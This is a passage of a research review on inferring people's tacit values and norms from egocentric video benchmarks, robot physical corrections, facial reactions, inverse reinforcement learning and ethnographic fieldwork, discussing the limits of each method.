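| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.8% | – | 53.9% |

The description barely helped GPT-4o, but the video nearly doubled its score. No model given a description scored as well as the best models given video. Rezaei and colleagues conclude that these results prove "a fundamental limitation of language" in capturing things like spatial relationships, visible emotions and physical movement.

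The results don't support such a strong claim. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 41.5% from the same kind of description that GPT-4o read. This was about twice GPT-4o's score from descriptions and slightly higher than its score from video. The descriptions must therefore have contained a good deal of relevant information that GPT-4o didn't use. InternVL 2.5 scored much higher with the description than with the video, though probably because it handled video badly.

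The descriptions were also poor evidence of what language can do. Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of the weaker models tested, wrote them. It was instructed to write about 200 words, note the action in every third frame, and avoid "flowery or emotional language". A novelist or an experienced nurse would have described the same scenes differently. When Gemini answered from its own descriptions, its score fell from 41.7% to 14.7%.

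The models' scores without any scene are low partly because the researchers removed questions that a model could answer without one. Several models did worse than they would have by always picking the same option, probably because the remaining questions were those where the obvious answer was wrong. The benefit of seeing the scene would look smaller on an unfiltered set of everyday situations.

*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) reports a test of five models on five norms, in which the models judged norms better from text than from images. GPT-4o, the best of them, was 98.75% accurate from text and 92.5% from images. This is consistent with the EgoNormia result, because somebody who writes a scenario about a norm is likely to include the details that matter, while a model describing a video may not know which ones do. The difficulty may be more in knowing what to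 mention than in language itself, as Kamath and colleagues found with picture captions.

A better test would give people the written descriptions. If they scored close to 92.4%, the descriptions would contain nearly everything needed. If they did badly, researchers could ask skilled writers to describe the same clips and see how far scores still fell below 92.4%.

Even a large remaining gap would show only that a model needs visual information about the situation, not that the norm was missing from its training text. People have written plenty about helping a friend while staying out of trouble. A model may have learned this norm from text but fail to apply it because a poor description doesn't make clear that there is dry ground nearby.

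Rezaei and colleagues tried to improve the scores with text. They stored half of the questions as written descriptions, each with its correct action. For each new video, a model wrote a description, software found the five most similar stored descriptions, and GPT-4o received the actions that went with them. Its score rose from 39.8% to 49.2%, while five random examples raised it only to 41.3%. On 11 questions about videos filmed by a robot, its score rose from 1 to 5, while people scored 8. Examples of what people consider appropriate seem to help, but here the model received them as short sentences.

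### Newer models and disputed answers

Scores have risen since an early version of *EgoNormia*, in which the best model reached 45%, but it is hard to say by how much. The newest scores seem to be in *EgoGapBench* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which used 543 EgoNormia questions about scenes that included another person and scored only the choice of action. Gemini 3 Flash got 66.9% right and GPT-4o 56.7%. These questions were probably easier than the full set, on which GPT-4o had chosen the right action 45.1% of the time. Neither model is among the strongest today, and nobody seems to have published the strongest models' scores on the full test.

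Jung and colleagues then replaced "none of the above" with something that another person in the clip was doing. Gemini's score dropped to 32.4%, and the model chose the other person's action about half the time. Using an action from an unrelated video instead had little effect. Copying someone else isn't always wrong, so the researchers built a new test from photographs of scenes in which only one person can fill each role. In a photograph taken from behind home plate at a baseball game, the viewer is in the umpire's position and should not swing the bat. One person answered 94.5% of a sample correctly, and the best model, GPT-5.4, got 66.1% on the full set.

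Norms often depend on one's role, since a host and a guest should act differently. A model that recognises what everyone is doing but loses track of whose role it is in will apply the wrong norm. Training on more egocentric video may not fix this. When Jung and colleagues trained five smaller models on an existing collection of egocentric material, their average score on the new test fell from 29.9% to 18.2%. The researchers suspect that models learn to rely on the camera wearer's hands, which such footage often shows. Training one model on examples made for the purpose raised its score from 29.0% to 75.2%.

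People who reviewed the EgoNormia answers for *NoRA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also often disagreed with them, mainly because they thought the answers gave too little weight to safety and coordination. In a clip of someone mowing a lawn, the official answer is to rake up the clippings. Li and colleagues think the person should keep mowing the current strip, and that several other actions would be reasonable too.

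They therefore asked models to propose their own actions and support each with visible facts and reasons, then compared the results with human annotations. These annotations took 30 to 45 minutes per clip, compared with a median of 76 seconds in EgoNormia. Two annotators working separately on the same clips largely agreed about the relevant reasons (0.91 on a scale where 1 is full agreement) and the possible actions (0.81), but agreed less about which action to choose (0.61). Three other people watched 30 of the clips and said what they would do. Their answers matched the annotated actions less closely (0.257) than the 12 tested models' answers did over all 190 clips (0.281 to 0.386).

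Li and colleagues warn that the comparison was not controlled and that their lists leave out some reasonable actions, so it doesn't show that models know better than people how to behave. But the 92.4% reflects how well people agree when they choose from five options about clips on which earlier viewers also agreed. They agree much less when they have to decide for themselves. Much of that disagreement may be a real difference in values, which EgoNormia's selection of clips would have removed.

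### Correcting a robot by hand

A person who pushes a robot arm can convey something they might struggle to explain, such as how close to someone's face is too close. Robots traditionally treated a push as a disturbance and went back to their original path once the person let go. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argued in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* that a push is evidence about how the robot should do the task.

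Suppose a robot is carrying a mug across a table. Its plan depends on *features* of the path, such as its height above the table and how far the mug tilts, and on a weight for each that says how much to avoid it. The robot looks for the path with the lowest total cost, but it doesn't know what weights the person would choose. When the person pushes the arm, the robot works out the path that the push suggests, compares it with its own plan, and adjusts its weights:

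new weights = old weights − α × (features of corrected path − features of planned path)

Here α sets how much the robot learns from a single push. If the planned path averages 40 centimetres above the table and the push brings it down to 25, the difference in height is −15. With α at 0.01, the weight on height goes up by 0.15. The robot now penalizes height more, so it keeps the mug lower for the rest of the task, even after the person lets go.

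People's physical corrections are imprecise. Someone pushing a robot's arm lower may also accidentally tilt the mug it is holding, and the robot could learn that they want the mug tilted. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey and Bajcsy (2021) developed ways to reduce this unintended learning, and found that robots that learned from corrections performed better and left people more satisfied.

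A more serious limit is that someone has to choose the features in advance. If a person pushes a robot's arm away from a laptop, but the robot can represent only height and tilt, it cannot learn why. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes a method that lets the robot learn what the person wants from scratch, by comparing each demonstration, correction or choice with similar movements the person could have made instead. The robot can then learn considerations that no engineer listed, though it may need more examples to distinguish them from coincidences.

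Correcting a robot is a useful way to express values that are hard to put into words, because people can show what they mean and do so again in a new task. If someone can't explain their rule but keeps correcting different robots towards the same gentle approach, that is good evidence of something stable. But a correction is closer to a preference than to a value. Someone who makes a robot carry a mug lower might be worried about the carpet, the mug or the cat, and we can't tell which from their behaviour alone.

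*NormGym* (2026) tests whether language models can learn norms by interacting with others. A model has to complete a task while inferring and respecting a norm about access, procedure, coordination or the sharing of resources. The best model tested, Claude Opus 5, did both in 55.3% of cases, against 88% for people, although it completed the task almost every time. A language model that already knew the norms succeeded in 90.7% of cases. Working out an unspoken norm was apparently much harder than following it. It may therefore be worth putting tacit norms into words even for a machine that can see and act.

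### Reading faces

People can frown at a robot without meaning to tell it anything, whereas they push it deliberately. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to learn from such unintended reactions in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. They filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi drive around a grid, where it earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. Participants' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so they probably wanted it to score well. The researchers told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

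Software extracted facial movements and head position from the video, and the researchers trained a network to use these to predict how many points the taxi had just won or lost. The network received no information about the game, so the researchers could also apply it to other tasks. In an early test, it used live reactions to improve the taxi's driving. It could also rank a robot's performances at sorting cans for recycling, based on the reactions of people watching.

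Before training the network, six of the researchers tried the task themselves. They watched participants' faces alongside a version of the game that disguised the three kinds of object, then ranked the objects from best to worst for the taxi. Five did better than chance on average, but only one by clearly more than luck would explain. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is what guessing would give, that person averaged 0.57 and the whole group 0.21. The faces evidently carried some information about what had happened, but most of the researchers found it hard to read, even with only three kinds of object to tell apart.

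Cui and colleagues give several reasons why people's reactions are hard to interpret. A smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. People react at different speeds, and sometimes before the event. Some expressions last less than half a second. In ordinary surroundings, it is often unclear what a person is reacting to.

The researchers could interpret the faces because they knew what participants wanted, having given them a financial incentive to want it. Tacit values pose a further problem because nobody has that knowledge about a value its holder has never stated. A network trained on disappointment about money might also misclassify embarrassment, or the polite smile of someone whose host has just said something offensive.

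Other bodily signals have the same weakness. Heart rate and sweating rise with fear, delight, anger and exercise, so they can show that something aroused a person but not what it meant to them. Electrodes on the scalp can detect a brain response to an apparent mistake, but the person might be reacting to a broken rule, a clumsy movement or just a surprise. Gaze is more specific because it shows where someone looked, which is useful because Klingefjord and colleagues' values cards also describe what people attend to. But people may look at something because they want it, dread it or saw it move.

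These signals might be more useful for deciding when to ask a question, as when Fitbits triggered surveys in the European study of physical activity. Researchers wouldn't have to infer a value from a pulse, and they could record reactions too brief for people to remember at the end of the day. They would still miss values that people act on calmly, which probably include most of the values everyone takes for granted.

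### Do bodies have values of their own?

Geoffrey Miller includes embodied values among those that people rarely put into words. He argues that the human body has evolved thousands of mechanisms that the brain doesn't represent and can't describe, such as those that find and destroy cancer cells. He compares them to a thermostat, which has a goal even though it feels nothing. On this view, one can infer what the body values from what it works to maintain. An AI system that learns only from what people say and choose will miss these values, and asking won't help, because nobody can report what their liver needs. Miller concludes that AI systems would have to learn about them from evolutionary biology and medicine, and might need sensors in or on the body.

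In Miller's best examples, what people say conflicts with what their bodies need, and following their stated wishes literally would be disastrous. A girl with anorexia says she shouldn't eat today, while her heart and blood chemistry suggest that she could soon die. An athlete tells a robot sparring partner to come at her as hard as it can, but the robot needs information about how much pressure will break her elbow.

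The main objection is that regulating something is not the same as valuing it. A thermostat keeps heating an empty house, and it makes no difference to the thermostat if the heating fails. The immune system attacks a transplanted kidney much as it would an infection, but nobody thinks doctors override a patient's values by prescribing drugs to stop it. If a value is something a person considers worth caring about, stable blood sugar is a condition for having and pursuing values rather than a value in itself. It matters because the person wants to live, think clearly or avoid pain.

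This also explains Miller's examples. The athlete cares about her elbow, and the girl may care about many things she can't do if she dies. Bodily measurements show what those concerns require. Miller accepts that an AI system might sometimes have to put a person's wishes first, for example when someone with a terminal illness wants to die while their body is still working to keep them alive. That is easier to explain if the body matters because it matters to the person.

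Babies and people with advanced dementia are harder cases, because they may not be able to consider anything worth caring about in the way most adults can. But they can suffer and be comforted, and a change in breathing or muscle tension may be the best evidence of which is happening. Even if organs have no values, an AI system that cares for people needs detailed knowledge of their bodies, so Miller's practical advice is more convincing than the theory.

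### What a camera changes and what it leaves out

People who know a camera is running, and those around them, may tidy up, put off an argument or be more patient with their children. Evidence suggests that experience sampling changes behaviour only a little, but video may change it more because it lets strangers watch the act itself. Longer recordings might help, if people gradually forget about the camera. People are also likely to switch the camera off, or refuse to wear it, at moments of grief, worship, sex or conflict, and others present may not have consented to being recorded. Found text often covers these moments better, since people write about all of them.

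Who judges the videos also matters. Volunteers in nine countries, including India, Japan and Rwanda, filmed the videos in Ego4D, but all of the EgoNormia annotators lived in the United States. Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge that norms differ between cultures. For a scene filmed in a Japanese home, the right answer in their test is what people living in the United States consider appropriate there. Filming in more countries won't correct this unless people from those countries also judge the videos.

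Rezaei and colleagues gave the models one still image per second, arranged in a grid, with no sound. This was a sensible choice at the time, since Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45.3% with the grid and 32.3% with ordinary video. But it left out some of the most relevant information. Silent stills can't show that a passenger is talking too loudly in a quiet carriage, or that someone hesitated for half a second before accepting an invitation.

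Finally, video labels usually consist of words, which can leave out the very details the video was supposed to capture. GPT-4o wrote the EgoNormia options under instructions to avoid adverbs and any words describing emotion or manner, probably to avoid giving the answer away. An option can therefore include putting a hand on a patient's arm, but not how lightly or for how long, and a nurse's tacit knowledge lies largely in those details.

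*NormAct* (2026) goes further in this direction. It tests whether AI agents follow norms that nobody has mentioned to them. To help the agents, the researchers trained a second model to look at a scene and state the norm that applies. They generated 1,100 first-person images with AI, then gave GPT-5.4 each image and the relevant rule and had it write a two-sentence training target. The trained model's hints were right in 67.3% of 550 scenarios, and *NormAct* reports that they made agents considerably better at following norms. This is an easy way to remind a model of a norm that somebody has already written down, but it uses no recordings of people, so it can't reveal a norm that the researchers hadn't thought of.

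Researchers could keep more of what video captures by letting people answer without words. They could show viewers two versions of a scene that differ only in how close someone stands or how long that person waits before speaking, and ask which feels right. Viewers could also adjust the distance until nothing bothers them. If people from the same place settled on similar distances but gave different explanations, or none, the recording would have captured something they had not put into words.

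## Why does watching behaviour not settle what people value?

Even a complete recording of someone's life would show only what they did. A developer would have to infer their values from that behaviour, usually through *inverse reinforcement learning*, a method Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and learns to act so that the total is high. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

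Developers want the reward function rather than just a copy of the behaviour because it can guide an AI system in situations the person never faced. Inferring it from behaviour works well for some purposes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on these estimates improved route quality by 16–24%. Routes are a favourable case, though, because people choose them often, usually have real alternatives, and soon find out how long the journey took.

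### The noisy-choice model

People don't always choose what they value most. Most methods therefore assume that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its value), or in full:

P(action) = exp(β × value of the action) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

The *value* of an action is the total reward the person can expect from it, including whatever it leads to later. The exponential function, exp, turns every value into a positive number and makes the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their values. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β describes how reliably the person picks the better action. If β is 0, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the best. If two actions have values of 3 and 1, the person picks the better one 55% of the time when β is 0.1, 88% when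 it is 1, and 99.8% when it is 3.

Economists use the same formula but usually interpret it differently. They assume that people choose exactly what they prefer, for reasons the observer can only partly see, as Rawat and Rust explain. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) instead derives the formula from the assumption that people settle for something close to the best option.

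On this model, wavering reveals how strongly someone prefers one option to another. Someone who works late every evening shows only that they rank work above going home, but if they do so 88% of the time, an observer can also infer by how much. However, people may waver for other reasons. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) shows that a rational person who has to choose between options they cannot rank will look like someone who makes mistakes. An observer might conclude that a woman torn between her career and her family slightly prefers her career, when in fact she ranks neither above the other.

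### A skipped dinner

Suppose a man's family has dinner together every Friday, but he works late instead 88% of the time. The three explanations below all set β to 1.

| Explanation | Value of working late | Value of dinner | How he plans | Numbers that enter the formula | Chance of working late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, prefers work | 3 | 1 | Counts every benefit in full | 3 and 1 | 88% |
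| Short-sighted, prefers dinner | 3, all tonight | 10, all in later years | Counts later benefits at a tenth | 3 and 1 | 88% |
| Reversed planner and reward | −3 | −1 | Flips the sign of every value | 3 and 1 | 88% |

In each case, the probability is exp(3) ÷ (exp(3) + exp(1)), or about 88%. But the right help depends on the explanation. An AI assistant should probably decline the invitations for a man who prefers work, and keep Friday evenings free for one who is short-sighted. The reversed man also prefers dinner, because −1 is better than −3, but tends to do whatever he values less. This is implausible for a real person, but it fits his behaviour as well as the other explanations do.

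### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is general. They use the word *planner* for the process that turns a person's wants, or *reward function*, into actions, including any biases and mistakes. Behaviour depends on both the planner and the reward function, but an observer sees only the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observations of behaviour cannot help.

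Behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function, because for every reward function some planner would produce the observed behaviour. The easiest such planner to construct ignores the reward and does whatever the person does. An AI system trying to help the person from behaviour alone could not rule out causing a loss at least half as large as the worst possible.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Adding a little code that applies the planner to the reward turns any such program into one that produces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.

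Some absurd explanations are about that simple. One combines a reward of zero for everything with the planner that ignores rewards. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds little more than two minus signs to an explanation, so preferring simpler explanations barely helps to distinguish what someone wants from the opposite.

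Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible explanations are more complicated because they have to specify how strong each bias is. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for chocolate more than how much they will pay for wine. Judgments about what counts as a bias also vary between cultures, and even with the order of questions. This part of the argument is an unproven conjecture, but the problem of the reversed explanation doesn't depend on it.

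People constantly guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasoning well, which they could not have learned from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*. Developers can build in such assumptions too. For example, assuming that people don't systematically try to fail rules out the reversed explanation. Deciding whether the man at the office is short-sighted or just prefers work is harder, and his own family might disagree.

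### Untested values and forced choices

Behaviour shows nothing about a value that has never affected a choice. A clerk whom nobody has ever tried to bribe leaves the same record whether she would accept or refuse. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove more generally, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, that rewards in situations a person could never reach can be set to anything without changing the data. If the person always acts optimally, the data also reveal very little about the rewards in situations they could have reached but didn't.

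A value may also be relevant but hard to see in what someone does. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so its distance from the laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. The robot cannot tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or is just too busy with the cup to attend to it.

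Constraints can be even more misleading. The sum in the noisy-choice formula covers the actions available to the person, and an observer may be wrong about what these are. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies this problem. Suppose dinner is worth 3 to the man and work 1, so that he works late on 12% of the Fridays when he is free to choose. If his boss makes him stay on 86% of Fridays, he will work late on 88% overall. An observer who doesn't know about the boss will conclude that he prefers work to dinner.

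This matters most for people who write little or cannot speak freely, because the pressures that keep their values out of written records can also restrict what they do. Recording their behaviour to make up for the missing text could lead an AI system to treat what they put up with as what they want.

### Assumptions about human error

One reply is to take the missing assumptions from psychology. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, who inferred people's preferences and specific biases, such as short-sightedness, at the same time. The skipped dinner shows how this could be done. If the man's family asks him on Monday to commit to a plan for Friday, the benefits of both work and dinner are in the future. If he is short-sighted, he counts both at a tenth of their full value, which makes work worth 0.3 and dinner 1, and his chance of choosing work falls to 33%.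 If he is rational and prefers work, that chance stays at 88%.

This test separates the two explanations only if the observer assumes that what the man values stays the same from Monday to Friday. Otherwise, he might be rational but enjoy making promises and not mind breaking them. The test is also easier because it compares only two explanations. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, allow for every possible reward function and find that behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to work out the best course of action for people who are short-sighted in the way psychologists describe.

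A model that fits behaviour well may still rest on wrong assumptions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the noisy-choice model can fit any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring, but that the resulting reward need not be the person's own. Rawat and Rust describe how to get a perfect fit by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it, which amounts to assuming that people want whatever they usually do.

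Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far people can depart from the standard models before an observer draws wrong conclusions. This helps identify which modelling mistakes matter, but *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) argues that it is unrealistic to expect any model of human behaviour to be completely free of error.

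People may also still be learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone learn, such as a film fan trying different genres before settling on thrillers. An observer who assumes only that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero can infer which option the person ends up preferring, but not how much they value the others. Inferring more requires stronger assumptions about how the person learns.

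### Words and corrections as evidence

Jeon and colleagues reply differently, by treating everything a person does or says as a choice that carries some information about what they want. Someone who switches off a robot could have let it continue, so they probably thought it was about to do something bad. If a carpet beside a paved path is still pristine, people have probably been avoiding it, even if nobody mentioned a rule. Speech works similarly. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still, but a person who wanted that would probably have said so.

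The observer then combines the evidence by multiplying probabilities. Suppose the man says he wishes he had gone to dinner. If he preferred dinner, he might say this 80% of the time. If he preferred work, he might still say it 20% of the time out of politeness. An observer who thought the two explanations equally likely should now favour dinner by 4 to 1. A second such remark would raise this to 16 to 1 if it were independent of the first. But if the first remark was only polite, the second is likely to be as well, so it should raise the odds by less.

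Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to speech, because speech is a kind of behaviour. The 80% and 20% are assumptions about how values lead to words, just as β is an assumption about how values lead to actions. But researchers can partly check such assumptions by comparing people's stated reasons with their choices, as experiments on introspection have done. Words and actions also tend to mislead for different reasons. For example, politeness may explain what the man says, but not why he chose dinner on Monday.

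Much of the recent work in robotics combines watching people with asking them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* describes a robot that looks for task features that vary widely between demonstrations, since people tend to keep steady whatever they are attending to. The robot then says that it is uncertain about, for example, the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that take this into account. Merker and colleagues found that this method recovered people's preferences better than asking about random features or collecting more demonstrations.

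In a simulated task from *QuickLAP* (2025), adding language to physical corrections cut the error in the inferred reward from about 0.10 to 0.044. A version that updated its estimate from language alone did equally well, although its language model also received a description of the correction. *Masked IRL* (2025) reports that using instructions and demonstrations to resolve ambiguities in each other required up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than earlier methods that used language.

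These experiments involve simple tasks with known features, though, and nobody has a list of the values that people have never noticed.

People can also compare situations they have never been in. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons narrow down the possible rewards more than demonstrations or corrections do, because a person can compare any two courses of action, even ones that start from different situations. An interviewer could therefore ask the clerk about a bribe that nobody has offered her. Her answer would be hypothetical, but an observer could not get one from her past behaviour.

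### When ambiguity is harmless

An AI system doesn't always need to know exactly what someone values. Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity causes no trouble if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. For example, the best action stays the same if all the rewards are doubled, or if a bonus is added for arriving somewhere and taken back on leaving, with a small adjustment for the delay. The researchers show that most kinds of data are enough to find the best actions in the environment the data came from.

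The learned reward may be almost useless as a guide in a new environment, where the same actions have different consequences. Skalse and colleagues prove a strong version of this for rewards that depend on what happens after an action. In the skipped dinner example, a canteen that only needs to know how many staff will stay on an ordinary Friday can ignore why the man stays, but an assistant needs to know his reasons to advise him on whether to accept a job with shorter hours.

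These results also depend on the observer knowing how the person plans, so they don't solve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised. They show which uncertainties about the reward would matter even if the observer knew this.

### What more recordings can fix

Recording more ordinary Fridays would make the 88% estimate more precise, but every explanation would fit as well as before. The margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way after 50 Fridays, and about one after 5,000, which would take nearly a century to record.

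Recordings from different circumstances are more useful. Footage of the man's boss ordering him to stay would reveal the constraint, and footage from a week when the office is closed would show what he does without it. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments is enough to identify their rewards, apart from a constant added to all of them. But the proof, too, assumes that the observer knows how the person plans.

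Sometimes an observer has to change people's circumstances deliberately to learn what they value. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who repeatedly tries different options while an AI system sees only their choices. Suppose the person mistakes half of all bad outcomes for good ones. An option that turns out well 40% of the time will seem to them to do so 70% of the time. However long the system watches, their choices will follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased person whose option does turn out well 70% of the time. A camera might help by also recording outcomes, but it cannot record an outcome such as how good a dinner was for the person eating it.

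Biechy and colleagues prove that making an option fail several times in a row can expose confirmation bias, where people discount bad news about something they already believe in. An unbiased person gives up on the option, while a biased one keeps choosing it. The test can fail for biases that don't depend on what people believe, and it is still unknown whether watching people without intervening could detect confirmation bias. Probably few families would also agree to let researchers spoil their dinners for the test.

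More varied recordings can therefore reveal constraints, help researchers test for particular biases and cover situations that earlier footage missed. But they cannot show what someone would do in a situation that never arises, or supply the assumptions needed to tell a value from a mistake. For the man at the office, the easiest next step is to ask him whether he minds missing dinner, and then see what he does when he has a free Friday.

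## What does living alongside people reveal that asking them does not?

Asking the man at the office about his missed dinners, and then watching what he does on his next free Friday, would take a few weeks at most. Ethnographers ask and watch for a year or more, living or working among a group of people and writing an account of how they live and what their actions mean to them. They can ask about a quarrel minutes after it happens, and compare what someone tells them with what the same person tells a cousin. The method ought to help most with values that people don't notice until something disturbs them, and with people who write little or wouldn't speak freely to a stranger.

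### Participant observation

Ethnographers mainly use *participant observation*, which means joining in people's everyday life while studying it. Bronisław Malinowski's fieldwork in the Trobriand Islands, now part of Papua New Guinea, between 1915 and 1918 became the model for this method. Many earlier anthropologists had relied on reports from missionaries and travellers. A typical stay lasts one to three years, according to *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026), a review of what anthropology could offer AI research.

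Researchers need somebody's permission to join a community or workplace, and who gives it affects what people tell them. Workers will say different things to a researcher introduced by their manager than to one who started on the night shift. When the anthropologists Clifford and Hildred Geertz arrived in a Balinese village in 1958, the villagers ignored them. The villagers began talking to them about ten days later, after police raided an illegal cockfight and the couple ran away with everybody else instead of showing their papers.

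Long stays matter because people can keep up appearances for an afternoon, but seldom for a year. A year also includes every annual festival, and usually some illnesses, deaths and disputes. Researchers jot brief notes during the day and write them up in full the same evening. They record what they saw and heard separately from what they think it meant, so that someone can reinterpret the observations later.

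Many researchers also learn a local skill. The sociologist Loïc Wacquant trained for three years at a boxing gym in Chicago. He once punched a far better sparring partner as hard as he could, assuming that someone so much stronger wouldn't mind. The other boxer complained to the coach. In sparring, the stronger boxer holds back, and the weaker one mustn't take advantage of that restraint. Boxers could probably have explained the general idea if an interviewer had thought to ask. But the acceptable force varies from one pair to the next, and Wacquant could learn that only in the ring.

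Researchers also check their interpretations with the people they describe. As with values cards, people's agreement alone is weak evidence that an interpretation is right, so it helps to ask people on opposite sides of a dispute. A researcher can also predict who will take offence at the next wedding, and then check whether the prediction was right.

### Thick description

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined several boys who each rapidly close one eye. One has a twitch, another is winking at a friend, and a third is making fun of the second boy's clumsy wink. The movements all look the same. A *thin description* covers only the movement, while a *thick description* includes what it means to the people involved. In 1973, Clifford Geertz adopted "thick description" as the term for what ethnographers try to produce.

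A description is thick when it conveys what an action meant, as "he was mocking his friend" does. A slow-motion film of the eyelid would add detail but still be thin. To recognize the mockery, an observer has to know about the earlier wink and who was watching.

Geertz's best-known example is the Balinese cockfight. In important fights, the owners and their allies bet large sums at even odds on birds they had tried to match closely. Geertz noticed that a man hardly ever bet against a bird that belonged to his own kin, even if he expected it to lose. He concluded that the men were really staking their standing and loyalties, and that large bets showed how much these mattered. Someone inferring rewards from the stakes and odds alone might conclude instead that the men enjoyed risk or were bad with money.

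### Rules that show when someone breaks them

In the 1960s, the sociologist Harold Garfinkel ran what sociologists call *breaching experiments*, in which students broke everyday rules and recorded what happened. In one, students behaved like lodgers at home for between 15 minutes and an hour. They were polite and formal, and spoke only when spoken to. Most families were bewildered or angry. Relatives asked whether the student was ill or annoyed with them. When one student asked permission to take a snack from the fridge, the mother pointed out that the student had been doing so for years without asking.

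The families evidently took casualness as a sign of closeness and its absence as coldness, but few people would list "don't be too polite" among their family's values.

A breach shows that a rule exists and roughly how much people mind, but not always which value lies behind it. The relatives themselves had several theories. A breach can also show that a rule is weaker than people believe. Garfinkel told other students to haggle over goods with fixed prices. Many dreaded it and some refused. The rule had survived partly because hardly anyone tested it, and those who haggled several times often found that it could work.

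Deliberate breaches of social rules upset people who haven't agreed to take part, so ethics committees might not allow some of them today. Fieldworkers rarely need to break rules on purpose, because as newcomers they break them by accident, as Wacquant did, and over a year they see other people break them.

In *Crime and Custom in Savage Society* (1926), Malinowski describes a rule that Trobrianders stated more strictly than they enforced it. They belonged to their mother's clan, and they told him that sex between members of the same clan was horrifying and could cause disease or death. During his fieldwork, a young man killed himself. Malinowski later learned that the man had been having an affair with a cousin on his mother's side, and that a rival had insulted him for it in front of the village. People had known about the affair and disapproved, but had done nothing. Malinowski found that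 affairs within a clan were fairly common, and that people tolerated them if the couple were discreet.

An interviewer would have recorded the rule, and a researcher who only counted affairs would have concluded that it meant little, but neither would have learned how much depended on keeping affairs private. People did believe in the stated rule, or the insult would not have hurt. But Malinowski pieced most of this together afterwards from what others said, and another observer might have interpreted it differently.

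### Cameras and postcards

Designers can rarely spend a year in a village, so they have developed shorter methods. In *photo-elicitation*, people talk to an interviewer about photographs, often ones they took themselves. Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche (2009) argued in *Values as Lived Experience* that designers who start from a standard list of values, such as privacy and autonomy, may overlook local ones. In one of their cases, homeless people photographed their daily lives and then explained the pictures.

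A photograph gives the interviewer something specific to ask about, much as an incident does in the critical decision method. But people photograph what they think is worth showing, which brings back reporting bias. An interviewer may learn more by asking about something ordinary in the background.

Gaver, Dunne and Pacenti (1999) developed *cultural probes*, which are packs of small creative tasks. They gave older people in Norway, the Netherlands and Italy postcards to answer, maps to mark and a disposable camera. The tasks included passing on an important piece of advice, marking where they went to daydream, and photographing something boring. Asking for something boring makes people look at what they would normally leave out.

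The designers who invented probes wanted inspiration rather than measurements. In 2004, Gaver and colleagues complained that other researchers were treating probes as surveys and summarising the answers. It is therefore hard to say how accurately the answers reflect people's values, and the inventors would probably object to judging probes by their accuracy.

Software may take over some of this work. *Not Everything That Counts Can Be Counted* (2025) describes the Ethnobot, a chatbot that asks people for short anecdotes while they use a service. Most such tools are still prototypes.

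### Arguments for thicker alignment

Alondra Nelson, a social scientist and former acting director of the White House science office, has proposed *thick alignment* for AI. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Overview of the Ethics in AI Annual Lecture with Alondra Nelson* describes this as analysing AI systems in their social context, including how people use them, who has power over whom, and what incentives are involved. Nelson contrasts it with thin alignment, the narrower technical task of encoding values in a model.

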